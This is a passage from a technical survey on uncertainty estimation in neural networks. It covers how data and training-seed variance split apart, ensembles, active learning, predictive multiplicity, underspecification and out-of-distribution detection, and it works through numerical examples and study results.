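The subtraction is necessary because the mean of $S$ networks still contains $1/S$ of the procedural variation. If $V_D$ is 1, $V_P$ is 9 and there are ten seeds, the variance of the means is about 1.9, nearly twice the correct value.

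Jain and Bates made the corresponding split for mutual information, using bootstrap resamples as the training sets. Let $q_{d,s}$ be the prediction from resample $d$ and seed $s$, $\bar q_d$ the average over seeds, and $\bar q$ the average over everything. Then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar q)-\mathbb{E}_{d,s}[H(q_{d,s})]}_{\text{bootstrap estimate}}=\underbrace{H(\bar q)-\mathbb{E}_d[H(\bar q_d)]}_{\text{data part}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_d\big[H(\bar q_d)-\mathbb{E}_s[H(q_{d,s})]\big]}_{\text{procedural part}}.$$

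Suppose one resample gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 under two seeds, and another gives 0.5 and 0.3. The bootstrap estimate is 0.16 bits, of which 0.12 come from the difference between resamples and 0.04 from the difference between seeds.

Jain and Bates trained 25 networks on each of 25 resamples for three tasks, and 10 networks on each of 10 resamples for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The data part was smaller than the procedural part in every task. On average it was 0.11 times as large for CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs), 0.30 for ImageNet, 0.37 for news articles and 0.66 for a set of only 900 skin images. The true ratios are probably lower, because these figures are plain averages without the subtraction in step 5. When disagreement is small, omitting that subtraction adds about $1/S$ to the ratio, which is 0.04 for CIFAR-10 and 0.10 for ImageNet.

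Training a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data, as Jain and Bates suggest, but only for the first few networks, because averaging reduces only the procedural part. On CIFAR-10, averaging about nine networks brings that part down to the level of the data part, and for the skin images two are more than enough. With more networks than that, most of the remaining variation comes from the training sample. More data can also reduce the procedural part, as it did in the synthetic regression of Jiménez and colleagues.

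Jain and Bates show that the bootstrap estimate approaches the Bayesian mutual information as the amount of data grows, under the same assumptions as the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. They admit that these assumptions are doubtful for deep networks.

### A deep ensemble against a reference

Jiménez and colleagues used a synthetic regression task, so they could draw as many training sets as they liked. They trained 10 networks on each of 20 training sets and used the spread of all 200 predictions as a reference for judging the estimate from a ten-member deep ensemble trained on one set. The ensemble's estimate was closer to the procedural part of the reference than to the whole, as expected from the theory, because all ten members were trained on the same data.

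With 100 training cases, the average variance was 0.041 in the reference and 0.007 in the ensemble. With 500 cases, it was 0.013 and 0.004. The data variation that the ensemble missed probably explains only part of the gap. The procedural part of the variance was larger than the data part at almost every input, so the ensemble seems to have missed some procedural variance as well.

The match was closer on the New York taxi trips, where the reference came from 100 separate subsets of about 12,000 trips, with five networks trained on each. The reference's average variance was 0.0129, and the ensemble's estimate was 0.0083. Procedural variation made up 0.0096 of the reference variance, and the remaining 0.0033 is the data part. However, each mean covers only five seeds, so more than half of that 0.0033 could be leftover procedural variation if Jiménez and colleagues did not subtract it.

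Jiménez and colleagues write that all the other methods also gave estimates below the reference. On the synthetic problem, their averages support this for Monte Carlo dropout, bootstrap ensembles and Gaussian processes, but not for every method. With 500 cases, a Laplace approximation gave 0.49 and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples from the posterior, gave 0.38, both at least about thirty times the reference. Variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, gave an estimate above the reference with 100 cases and below it with 500. Jiménez and colleagues attribute the high Bayesian estimates to the methods failing to learn the function, so a high estimate is not evidence that a method has captured the missing variation.

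The bootstrap ensemble is the most surprising case. Its members train on different data, which *JUCAL* predicts will make an ensemble more diverse, yet its average variance was slightly lower than the deep ensemble's on both problems. Each member trained on a resample 60% of the size of the training set, but the whole ensemble still depended on one original sample.

The table gives the sources that each method can register in principle. "Systematic error" stands for approximation error and estimation bias together.

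| Method | Training-sample variation | Procedural variation | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | No | Yes | No |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Roughly, if the approximation is good | No, only one training run | No |
| Laplace or variational posterior | Roughly, around one solution | No | No |
| Sampled Bayesian posterior | Yes, if the class and prior are suitable | No | No |
| Bootstrap ensemble | Yes, within the range of the data | Yes, but mixed in | No |
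| Separate subsets, one seed each | Yes, after rescaling | Yes, but mixed in | No |
| Two-way design | Yes, separately | Yes, separately | No |
| Second model that predicts errors | Only as part of the total | Only as part of the total | Only as part of the total |

### Choosing which examples to collect

If the sample is too small, the developer can collect more examples, but labelling them costs money. In active learning, the developer trains a model on a small labelled set, scores a pool of unlabelled examples, pays for labels on the highest-scoring ones and retrains. Epistemic uncertainty seems the natural score, because more labels cannot reduce noise. A common choice is the mutual information from the entropy split, called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) in this field. Margin sampling is a simpler rule that selects the examples for which the model's two most probable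 classes are closest in probability. It does not separate noise from epistemic uncertainty.

Recent comparisons give little support to using epistemic scores to choose which examples to label. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared many uncertainty methods on two tabular data sets and CIFAR-10. On the tabular data, no method did better than an ordinary network with margin sampling, and most did no better than the same network with randomly chosen examples. Total uncertainty was consistently a better score than epistemic uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues suggest that this is because noise is high near the boundary between classes, where labels are useful. On CIFAR-10, ensembles matched the ordinary network with margin sampling even when their examples were chosen at random, and they beat it mainly because they predict better.

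Poor estimates of epistemic uncertainty could explain these results. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), using images with several human labels each and treating the distribution of votes as the truth. This let them compute the model's actual excess risk at every image and use it as the score for choosing labels. On a group of image collections, this score was about as good as random selection or worse. For estimating ages from faces, it reduced the test error by about 3% to 8% relative to random selection. In both cases, using ordinary scores such as the entropy of the prediction generally led to better choices of labels.

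Excess risk measures how wrong the model is at one input, while the value of a label depends on how much it improves the model across all inputs. Suppose one kind of scene makes up 1 in 10,000 cases and has an excess risk of 0.20, which one label would halve. That label lowers the average risk by 0.00001. Another kind makes up a tenth of all cases and has an excess risk of 0.01, which one label would cut by a tenth. That label lowers the average risk by 0.0001, ten times as much. The best single label is the one with the largest expected error reduction, but computing this exactly requires retraining the model for every candidate input and every label it could receive.

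However, Khorasani and colleagues found that scoring their synthetic images by exact excess log loss used labels more efficiently than standard scores did. Those images contain very little noise. On one of the two collections, a perfect classifier would be wrong only 0.23% of the time. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* used real images on which people disagree, so its results are probably a better guide for ambiguous data. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) found that, among epistemic scores, active learning gained most from one based on disagreement about the predicted label, and less from those that also count disagreement about the exact probabilities.

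Selecting examples that differ from one another can help more than selecting by either kind of uncertainty. The highest-scoring examples in a batch are often near-duplicates, such as consecutive frames of one video, so the developer pays several times for much the same information. In *BioDCASE* (2026), a challenge on labelling animal sounds, a rule called Core-Set that uses only diversity scored 0.460 on average precision over the course of labelling, compared with 0.399 for margin sampling and 0.390 for random selection. *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025) reports the same order, but with a much smaller lead for Core-Set over margin sampling. Final accuracies were 61.9% for random selection, 62.8% for BALD, 63.4% for margin sampling and 64.0% for Core-Set.

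These benchmarks measure average performance, which may not be what a car developer needs. If an error on a rare night scene is a thousand times as harmful as an error on an ordinary one, the rare scene in the example above is the better one to label.

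## Uncertainty from the optimisation run

Even a good training set does not determine which network training produces. Two training runs on the same images can produce networks that output 0.60 and 0.95 for the shape by the road, because training involves random choices unrelated to pedestrians.

### What differs between runs

The training software draws random starting weights and puts the examples in a random order. It often also flips or crops images at random, or applies dropout. Some runs can also end earlier than others if the developer stops training once the loss on held-out cases no longer improves.

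Fixing the random seed makes these choices repeatable, but the hardware can still introduce differences. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) explains that a graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum into parts, and the result depends on the order in which it combines them because it rounds after each addition. If each result is rounded to three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1000, while 1000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1010. The software may also switch between algorithms for the same operation.

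These differences start in the last digits, but training can amplify them. Summers and Dinneen found in 2021 that changing a single bit of the starting weights led to a very different final model. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied when in training this sensitivity arises. They trained a network partway, copied it, changed the copy slightly and continued training both with all other randomness removed. A tiny change to one weight early in training was enough to send the two networks to separate low points of the loss, but the same change later was not. Networks pre-trained on other data were orders of magnitude more stable, although further pre-training made some language models less stable.

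Researchers disagree about which random choice matters most. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) cites studies in which the starting weights mattered most and one in which the data order did. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) varied the starting weights, the data order and the dropout pattern one at a time, training 100 networks for each. On tabular data, the starting weights had the largest effect. For recordings of spoken letters, varying them gave accuracies with a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for either of the others. On images, the three sources differed much less, as one would expect if training amplifies any small difference.

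Engineers can also remove the hardware's contribution. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the training software for DeepSeek-V4, a large language model, is deterministic down to the last bit. This lets a developer recreate a network exactly, but it gives no reason to prefer that network to one trained from another seed.

### A fixed but arbitrary model

A deployed detector normally has one set of weights, so if it outputs 0.60 for an image today, it will output 0.60 for the same image tomorrow. Procedural variation measures how arbitrary that output is, since another equally legitimate training run would have given a different one. The developer sees this difference when retraining the network on the same data changes some decisions.

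Rounding can also make a trained model's output vary in use. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* describes how the order of additions in a language model depends on how many requests the GPU processes together, so the same weights can give different answers to the same question. Training several networks would not measure this variation.

### Errors that every run shares

Runs can also agree because they all stopped too early. Take the one-weight braking model again, which predicts $ws^2$ metres, where $s$ is the speed as a fraction of 100 km/h. With plenty of data and no penalty, the best fit is $w=60$. Suppose the starting weight is random with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, and each training step moves the weight a tenth of the remaining distance to 60.

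After 22 steps, about 9.8% of the gap remains. Runs from different starts give predictions at 100 km/h with a mean of 54.1 metres and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. An ensemble's spread would be only that 0.5 metres, although the average prediction is 5.9 metres too short. Averaged over all speeds, the expected squared error is 7.0 higher than that of the best fit, and this difference is the optimisation error. After another 22 steps, the mean is 59.4 metres and the standard deviation is 0.05 metres.

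Training for more steps would have revealed the problem, whereas adding more seeds would not. A developer can check for shared optimisation error by training for longer, or with another optimiser, and comparing the training loss. The developer also has to compare the loss on held-out cases, because stopping early can act as regularisation, and so a lower training loss does not always mean better predictions.

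### Wide networks as shifted kernel regressions

Huang and colleagues give a formula for how the random start affects a very wide network after training. The formula builds on kernel regression, which predicts the outcome for a new input from the outcomes of similar training inputs. A function $K$, the kernel, measures the similarity. Here the kernel is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output at another. In a sufficiently wide network, this kernel is practically the same for every random start and stays fixed during training.

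Let $s(x)$ be the output of the untrained network, with its random weights, for input $x$. Let $X$ be the training inputs and $\mathbf y$ their outcomes. After full training, the network's output is

$$\hat h(x)=s(x)+K(x,X)\,\big(K(X,X)+\lambda N I\big)^{-1}\big(\mathbf y-s(X)\big),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on moving away from the starting weights. Training thus adds to the starting function a kernel regression on whatever the starting function got wrong.

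Suppose the only training image has a true distance of 20 metres, and there is no penalty. A new image has a similarity of 0.8 to it, on a scale where the training image's similarity to itself is 1. One untrained network outputs 2 metres for the training image and 3 for the new one. Training raises the first output by 18 metres, to 20, and the second by 0.8 × 18 = 14.4 metres, to 17.4. Another untrained network outputs −2 and −1 metres. Training also brings its output for the training image to 20 metres, but its prediction for the new image is −1 + 0.8 × 22 = 16.6 metres.

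If the new image had a similarity of zero, training would leave the outputs at 3 and −1 metres. In this theory, a network's prediction far from the data stays at its random starting value.

### Why averaging helps

Averaging $m$ networks trained on the same data reduces the procedural variation to $1/m$ of its value for a single network, but leaves the training-sample variation unchanged. Once the training set is fixed, the runs are independent, so their deviations from the run average $\bar f_D$ partly cancel. But the networks all share the same $\bar f_D$, so averaging them cannot reduce how much $\bar f_D$ varies between training sets.

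In the earlier distance example, procedural variation was 1 square metre. If the predictions follow a bell curve, two developers who each train one network on the same data get answers within 1 metre of each other about half the time. If each averages eight networks, their answers are that close about 95% of the time. Both could still be several metres from the true distance, because they share a training set. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026) shows that bagging, which averages models trained on random resamples, can make any regression method with bounded outputs stable across seeds.

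### Removing the random start with one extra network

Averaging never removes procedural variation completely, and each additional network costs another training run. Huang and colleagues use the wide-network formula to calculate the effect of the start and subtract it:

1. Draw random starting weights and train a network on the data as usual.
2. Replace every training outcome with the average output of untrained networks for that input. With standard random weights and a very wide network, this average is zero. Otherwise, the developer can estimate it from many untrained networks, which takes little time.
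3. Train a second network on these artificial labels, from exactly the same starting weights as the first.
4. Subtract the untrained average from the second network's output. What remains is the effect of the start, which the developer subtracts from the first network's prediction.

In the one-image example, the artificial label is 0. From the first start, the second network outputs 3 + 0.8 × (0 − 2) = 1.4 metres for the new image, so the corrected prediction is 17.4 − 1.4 = 16 metres. From the other start, it outputs −1 + 0.8 × 2 = 0.6 metres, and the corrected prediction is again 16.6 − 0.6 = 16 metres. An average over infinitely many runs would also give 16 metres. The true distance may well differ from 16 metres, because the correction removes only procedural variation.

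When a network is trained to output zero, gradient descent stops at a solution close to the starting weights. The trained network outputs zero at the training inputs but keeps some of its starting function elsewhere, and the method depends on this remainder.

Huang and colleagues tested the correction on synthetic data in which the outcome is the sum of the sines of the inputs plus a little noise. The table gives mean squared errors in units of $10^{-5}$, averaged over ten repetitions.

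| Data | One network | Two averaged | Five averaged | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs, 128 samples | 66.8 | 62.8 | 42.2 | 36.8 |
| 2 inputs, 1,024 samples | 6.98 | 5.75 | 1.72 | 0.892 |
| 16 inputs, 1,024 samples | 316 | 191 | 120 | 74.4 |

With 2 inputs and 1,024 samples, the corrected prediction had about half the error of the five-network average and needed two training runs instead of five. The last row also supports the $1/m$ rule. If the correction removed all the procedural variation there, that variation accounts for 316 − 74.4 = 241.6 of the error. The rule then predicts errors of 195 for two networks and 123 for five, close to the measured 191 and 120.

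By the same reasoning, procedural variation, which comes from the random start, made up 45% of a single network's error with 2 inputs and 128 samples, but 87% with 1,024 samples. More data reduced both parts of the error, but the procedural part shrank more slowly.

### Confidence intervals from a few networks

Once the random start no longer matters, differences between corrected networks trained on different data reflect only the data. Huang and colleagues use these differences to build confidence intervals. With batching, the developer applies the correction to each of $B$ separate subsets and computes the mean and standard deviation $S$ of the $B$ predictions. The 95% interval is

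$$\text{mean}\pm t\,\frac{S}{\sqrt B},$$

where $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution with $B-1$ degrees of freedom. Two parts are enough, which means four networks, but then $t$ is 12.7. With five parts it is 2.8. For small data sets, Huang and colleagues recommend a variant that uses a few bootstrap resamples instead of separate parts.

They checked the intervals at one fixed input, using 100 newly generated training sets. With 16 input variables and 1,024 samples, the 95% intervals from batching contained the true value 95% of the time, and those from Monte Carlo dropout 87% of the time. The 87% has a standard error of about 3 points because there were only 100 repetitions. On average, the dropout intervals were twice as wide (0.076 against 0.039), but their centres were about 0.011 too high. Batching reached 95% coverage in all 16 combinations of variable count and sample size on these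 data, and dropout did so in eight. On some other synthetic data, the new intervals occasionally contained the true value less than 95% of the time.

The guarantees hold in the limit of large samples and depend on conditions that few practical networks meet. The networks must be extremely wide. In the experiments, each of the two hidden layers had 32 units per training example, or 32,768 units for 1,024 samples. The theory also requires every training step to be vanishingly small and use the full data set, and training to continue until the loss stops falling. This removes data order and stopping time as sources of variation, leaving only the starting weights. The method covers regression with squared loss, and Huang and colleagues left classification for future work.

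The intervals also describe the ideal prediction, not individual outcomes. If the interval for a distance is 14.8 to 15.2 metres and the noise variance is 4, about 95% of actual distances will lie between roughly 11 and 19 metres. A car that used the narrow interval to decide when to brake would often stop too late.

### How often individual predictions flip

Two networks that are each right in 60% of cases could both be right in as few as 20%. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) uses these figures to illustrate how equal accuracy can hide disagreement between fine-tuned language models. Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when models of nearly equal accuracy give conflicting predictions for the same case.

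In Apicella and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the networks' accuracy was about 86%, with a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point. Yet for up to about half the test images, at least two of the networks with near-best accuracy gave different labels. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the share was typically below 20%. These figures depend on the number of networks, because an image counts as conflicting if even one network's label differs from the rest. If each of 100 networks had an independent 1% chance of mislabelling a clear image, 63% of such images would count as conflicting.

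In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pre-trained networks on medical images. For each combination of data set and architecture, they trained the whole network 50 times, changing only the random starting weights of a new last layer. The share of images whose diagnosis depended on those starting weights ranged from 1.2% for one architecture on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds.

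Some of these models differ more in accuracy than "equally valid" suggests. The ultrasound test set has only 156 images, so models whose accuracies differed by up to 16 percentage points still counted as statistically indistinguishable. A test that compares models image by image found more differences. For one architecture on abdominal CT scans, only 12% of the other models were indistinguishable from the best one, although comparing against the best of 50 models exaggerates such gaps.

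More accurate models tended to be more stable. When Lockfisch and colleagues used a larger network for the ultrasounds, average accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 runs agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. On chest X-rays, the larger network was no more accurate, and that share hardly changed. But 5.2% of the X-rays switched between the stable and unstable groups, so the seed now affected results for a partly different set of patients.

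They also tested ensembles that answer only if all members agree and otherwise refer the case to a doctor. This made the answers more accurate and, in most cases, more consistent between ensembles. For some of the X-rays, however, the networks agreed on a wrong diagnosis, which this kind of ensemble gives as its answer without referring the case to a doctor.

### The case that the variation is harmless

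Jordan argues that most of the differences in accuracy between seeds come from the small size of test sets. He trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same recipe. Their average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points. But the runs that scored in the top quarter on one half of the test images beat the average by only 0.02 points on the other half, so their higher scores were mostly luck.

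The explanation is that each run makes its errors almost independently on different images. One test image was classified correctly by 36.2% of the networks and another by 60.7%. If the errors are independent, 0.362 × 0.607 = 22.0% of the networks should get both right, and 21.8% did. Under full independence, the standard deviation of test accuracy would be 0.145 points, while the measured value was 0.149. Only the excess reflects real differences in quality:

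$$\sqrt{0.149^2-0.145^2}\approx 0.03\text{ points}.$$

Fully trained networks from different seeds would therefore have almost the same accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images. Jordan also proves a rule for two-class problems. It applies if 70% of the cases that 70% of runs label "person" really are people, and likewise for every other percentage. If true accuracy also hardly varies between runs, the variance of test error is about the error rate divided by twice the number of test cases. With a 10% error rate and 1,000 test images, the standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points. If a developer reports that a new network beats the old one by half a point, the difference may be due only to the seed. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) shows how this variation increases the evidence needed for such claims in medical imaging.

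Recent work on other kinds of models also found mostly small differences. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared language models trained with three seeds on many tests of grammar. On a learning score from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02. The score compresses differences near chance level, so it is less informative about tests on which the models did badly. In *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026), retraining networks that simulate physical systems had little effect on their one-step accuracy, but the differences grew in some long-range forecasts.

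For a fleet of cars, Jordan's result means that the choice of seed would barely change the total number of errors on ordinary scenes, but would change which scenes they occur in. Whether that matters depends on the use. Lockfisch and colleagues cite an argument by the philosophers Creel and Hellman that an isolated arbitrary decision is not wrong in itself unless the person affected has some other right to a non-arbitrary one. They think patients arguably have such a right. Arbitrary errors can also fall unevenly on groups, and *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites work in which measures of fairness between groups varied substantially from run to run.

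Jordan's result has exceptions even for average accuracy. Networks trained for 4 passes through the data instead of 64 had real differences in accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.52 points. For the larger version of BERT, an older language model, the standard deviation after fine-tuning was 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller version. Pre-training can also go wrong. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) describes nine further versions of a 410-million-parameter language model, each trained from a different seed. Two had sudden spikes in training loss and became outliers in performance.

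### Equal accuracy, different behaviour under stress

The random seed affects accuracy more when test images differ from the training images. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated that their true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of objects.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) had already named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source but behave differently elsewhere. Suppose nearly everyone in the night-time training images wears a reflective vest. A detector could learn to look for vests or for human outlines, and would score well on similar images either way. If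 the seed determines which cue it learns, the developer will not find out which one it was until someone without a vest steps into the road.

Underspecification differs from a flaw in the data that misleads every run. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Those marks improved predictions on the training data, so the most accurate model would use them whatever the seed. An underspecified procedure can produce a model that relies on the right cue, but ordinary testing cannot identify that model.

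Their main method was to train the same network with different seeds and apply stress tests, which check behaviour that ordinary test data do not cover. Fifty ResNet-50 networks had an average accuracy of 75.9% on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Pairs of networks disagreed on 16% of the ordinary images, but on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual settings. Part of that increase comes from the choice of objects, since pairs disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary ImageNet images of the same classes.

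The variation in average accuracy on ObjectNet was only 0.2 points, so high disagreement between networks does not always mean that some are much better than others. Networks pre-trained on far more images disagreed less, at 6% on ImageNet and 25% on ObjectNet, but their accuracy still varied on some corrupted images, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points when the corruption changed the contrast.

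D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, differing only in the random start of the fine-tuning stage. The networks' performance varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on images from familiar types. Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration (the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies) on the four familiar camera types, but clearly different calibration on the new one. Among networks trained to identify skin conditions, accuracy on some skin types varied more than overall accuracy, but the small number of images could plausibly explain this for all but one type.

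Training many networks and keeping the one that does best under stress solves the problem only for the stresses tested. Among the 50 ImageNet networks, accuracy on one type of image corruption was only weakly related to accuracy on another, so the best network for pixelated images could be average on blurred ones.

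## Inputs that differ from the training data

In the stress tests of D'Amour and colleagues, the seed mattered most on images unlike those in the training set. The formulas so far assume one joint distribution $P$ for training and use, so they do not cover such images. A developer normally cannot observe the extra gap that Haußmann and colleagues added for distribution shift, and more data from the training distribution does not reduce it. Uncertainty estimates may not rise with this gap, since most are reliable only for cases from the training distribution.

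### Unfamiliar inputs and changed outcomes

The joint distribution is a product, $p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$, and either factor can change.

A change in $p(x)$ alone is called covariate shift. The best prediction for each input stays the same, but the mix of inputs changes. Suppose a pedestrian detector is wrong on 2% of daytime images and 20% of night images. If 1% of the test images are night images, the measured error rate is 2.2%. In a fleet that does 30% of its driving at night, it is 7.4%. Some inputs may also lie where the training set had no examples, and the prediction there depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

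If $p(y\mid x)$ changes, the same inputs lead to different outcomes. For example, a model might predict a car's braking distance from its speed. If the brakes wear, the average braking distance at 50 km/h might rise from 15 to 20 metres while the car travels at the same speeds as before. Any score computed from speed alone would then have the same distribution as before, so no threshold on it could detect the wear. The developer has to record actual braking distances and check the residuals, which would average about 5 metres near 50 km/h.

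Even the best possible detector of unfamiliar inputs would therefore miss the worn brakes, because its score does not depend on outcomes. Paplhám and colleagues note that this detector flags inputs for which the ratio $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$ is high, where $p_{\text{in}}$ is the density of inputs in training and $p_{\text{out}}$ their density in the other distribution. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score catches more inputs from the other distribution at the same false-alarm rate.

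### Agreement across a gap in the data

Brando and colleagues plotted a one-dimensional regression in which the networks of an ensemble made nearly the same predictions across a gap in the data, because similar networks interpolate in similar ways. Low disagreement therefore does not mean that an input resembles the training data. The networks might disagree more when inputs have many dimensions, but Brando and colleagues warn that disagreement is not guaranteed to be higher where data are sparser.

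Sometimes the agreement is justified. Suppose the recorded stops cover speeds up to 40 km/h and above 60 km/h. Networks trained on them would probably give similar predictions at 50 km/h, and those predictions would be right if braking works the same way at that speed. If the car switches to a gentler braking mode between 45 and 55 km/h, the predictions would agree just as closely but all be wrong.

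Another part of the same plot shows the reverse case, with familiar inputs but widely varying outcomes. The networks' predictions are still similar, because each network predicts the median outcome, which the data determine well. A monitor based on total uncertainty would flag these inputs as if they were unfamiliar.

### Density models

A density model estimates $p(x)$ from the training inputs, without using their labels, and flags new inputs whose density is low. Researchers usually evaluate such detectors by AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks an input from outside the training distribution as more unusual than one from inside it (0.5 is chance).

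The ideal ratio compares the density of familiar inputs with that of outside inputs, and a density model trained on familiar inputs estimates only the first. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which each input is a single number. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and outside inputs one centred on 2, both with a variance of 1. The correct density model flags numbers far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model centred far below 0 fits the familiar inputs very badly but reaches 0.92, because it treats larger numbers as more likely to be outside inputs, as the ideal ratio does. This advantage depends on where the outside inputs lie. If they were centred on −2, the badly fitting model's AUROC would be 0.08, while the correct model's would still be 0.86.

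Li and colleagues found a similar conflict in real data. They modelled the internal features of an image network as bell curves, one per class. Detection of inputs that differ from the training data improved steadily as they moved the shape of the curves away from the best fit.

High density also does not make an input typical. Suppose an image has 1,000 independent pixels, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The blank image, with every pixel at 0, has a density about $e^{500}$ times that of an ordinary sample, yet practically no sample looks like it. A detector that accepts any input above a density threshold would accept a blank image from a broken camera. Detectors can test for typicality instead, but Li and colleagues point out that typicality has several definitions, which can give very different results.

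### Distance in a network's features

A trained network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, from which the last layer computes the prediction. Distance detectors compare a new image's features with those of the training images. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class,

$$d(x)=\min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c),$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the feature vector, $\mu_c$ the average feature vector of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the features within classes. The covariance adjusts for how much each feature normally varies. If the features are uncorrelated, a deviation of 3 adds 9 to the distance when the standard deviation is 1, while a deviation of 10 adds only 1 when it is 10.

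The Mahalanobis distance fails to detect unfamiliar images if the network gives them the same features as familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then used the distance to detect images of dogs, which it had not been trained on. The AUROC was 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Training had not required the network to learn what separates dogs from cats, so the features of the two animals largely overlapped.

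Even when some features reveal the difference, the other features can obscure it. For networks trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues used the outside images to find the most informative directions among the features. Keeping only those directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one collection of outside images made detection worse for others, so a developer cannot choose the right directions without knowing which inputs the system will encounter.

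### Disagreement between networks

The spread of an ensemble's predictions can also help detect inputs that differ from the training data. In theory, this works well for very wide networks, because their predictions far from the data stay at their random starting values. Ordinary networks have no such guarantee. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, a study of networks that replace engineering simulations, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) note that ensemble disagreement "contains no explicit comparison with the training inputs". Disagreement rises only if the networks happen to respond differently to an input.

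Networks in an ensemble often disagree somewhat more on inputs that differ from the training data. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) tested an ensemble of five networks on hospital records, with intensive-care patients as the familiar group and newborns as the outside group. Mutual information, which measures disagreement among the networks, separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.752, compared with 0.701 for the ensemble's confidence in its most probable class. Mutual information therefore ranked the familiar patient as more uncertain than the newborn in about a quarter of comparisons. Hofman and colleagues found that deep ensembles were clearly better than a single network at detecting images far from the training set.

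Li and colleagues object that models disagree less as familiar data accumulate, which makes unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. They placed a Bayesian last layer on the features of an image network and trained it to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training data, it became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and its performance approached that of a single network without a posterior. Because the features were fixed, the experiment does not show how quickly the effect would appear in a full deep ensemble.

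### The objection to detectors trained on familiar data

According to Li and colleagues, distance and disagreement fail for the same reason. These detectors measure whether an input has unusual features or an uncertain label, but the developer wants to know whether it comes from another distribution. Training a network to separate cars from trucks does not reward it for learning features that would show this. The network may confidently label a dog as a truck if the dog shares the features that distinguish trucks from cars.

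Label uncertainty can be high for familiar inputs and low for unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several labelled objects, so their labels are uncertain even though the images are familiar. Scores based on label uncertainty separated these photographs from photographs of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. In tests of 14 image models, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

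To find out how much better any detector could do, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate familiar images from outside ones using a model's features. The classifier still made errors on the harder collections, and its error stayed above 5% even with features from the largest model, which had been pre-trained on internet-scale data. They call this error irreducible for any method that uses these features. This slightly overstates the result, because a non-linear classifier might separate some of the images that the linear one got wrong.

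The obvious fixes have drawbacks. Outlier exposure trains a network to be uncertain on a chosen set of images that belong to none of its classes. It improved detection of most new classes, but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar classes, which the network should still have recognised. Another fix adds a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network then put bottles and cans in the extra class, but often not hamsters and mice.

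Some apparent failures come from faulty tests. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, measured an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance, on a collection of scanned documents. The supposedly unfamiliar class, memos, had been in the training data, so the detector correctly treated it as familiar. Retraining without memos raised the AUROC to 0.911. However, the corrected tests also support Li and colleagues. In 19 settings, a classifier trained with labelled outside cases had AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such labels matched it.

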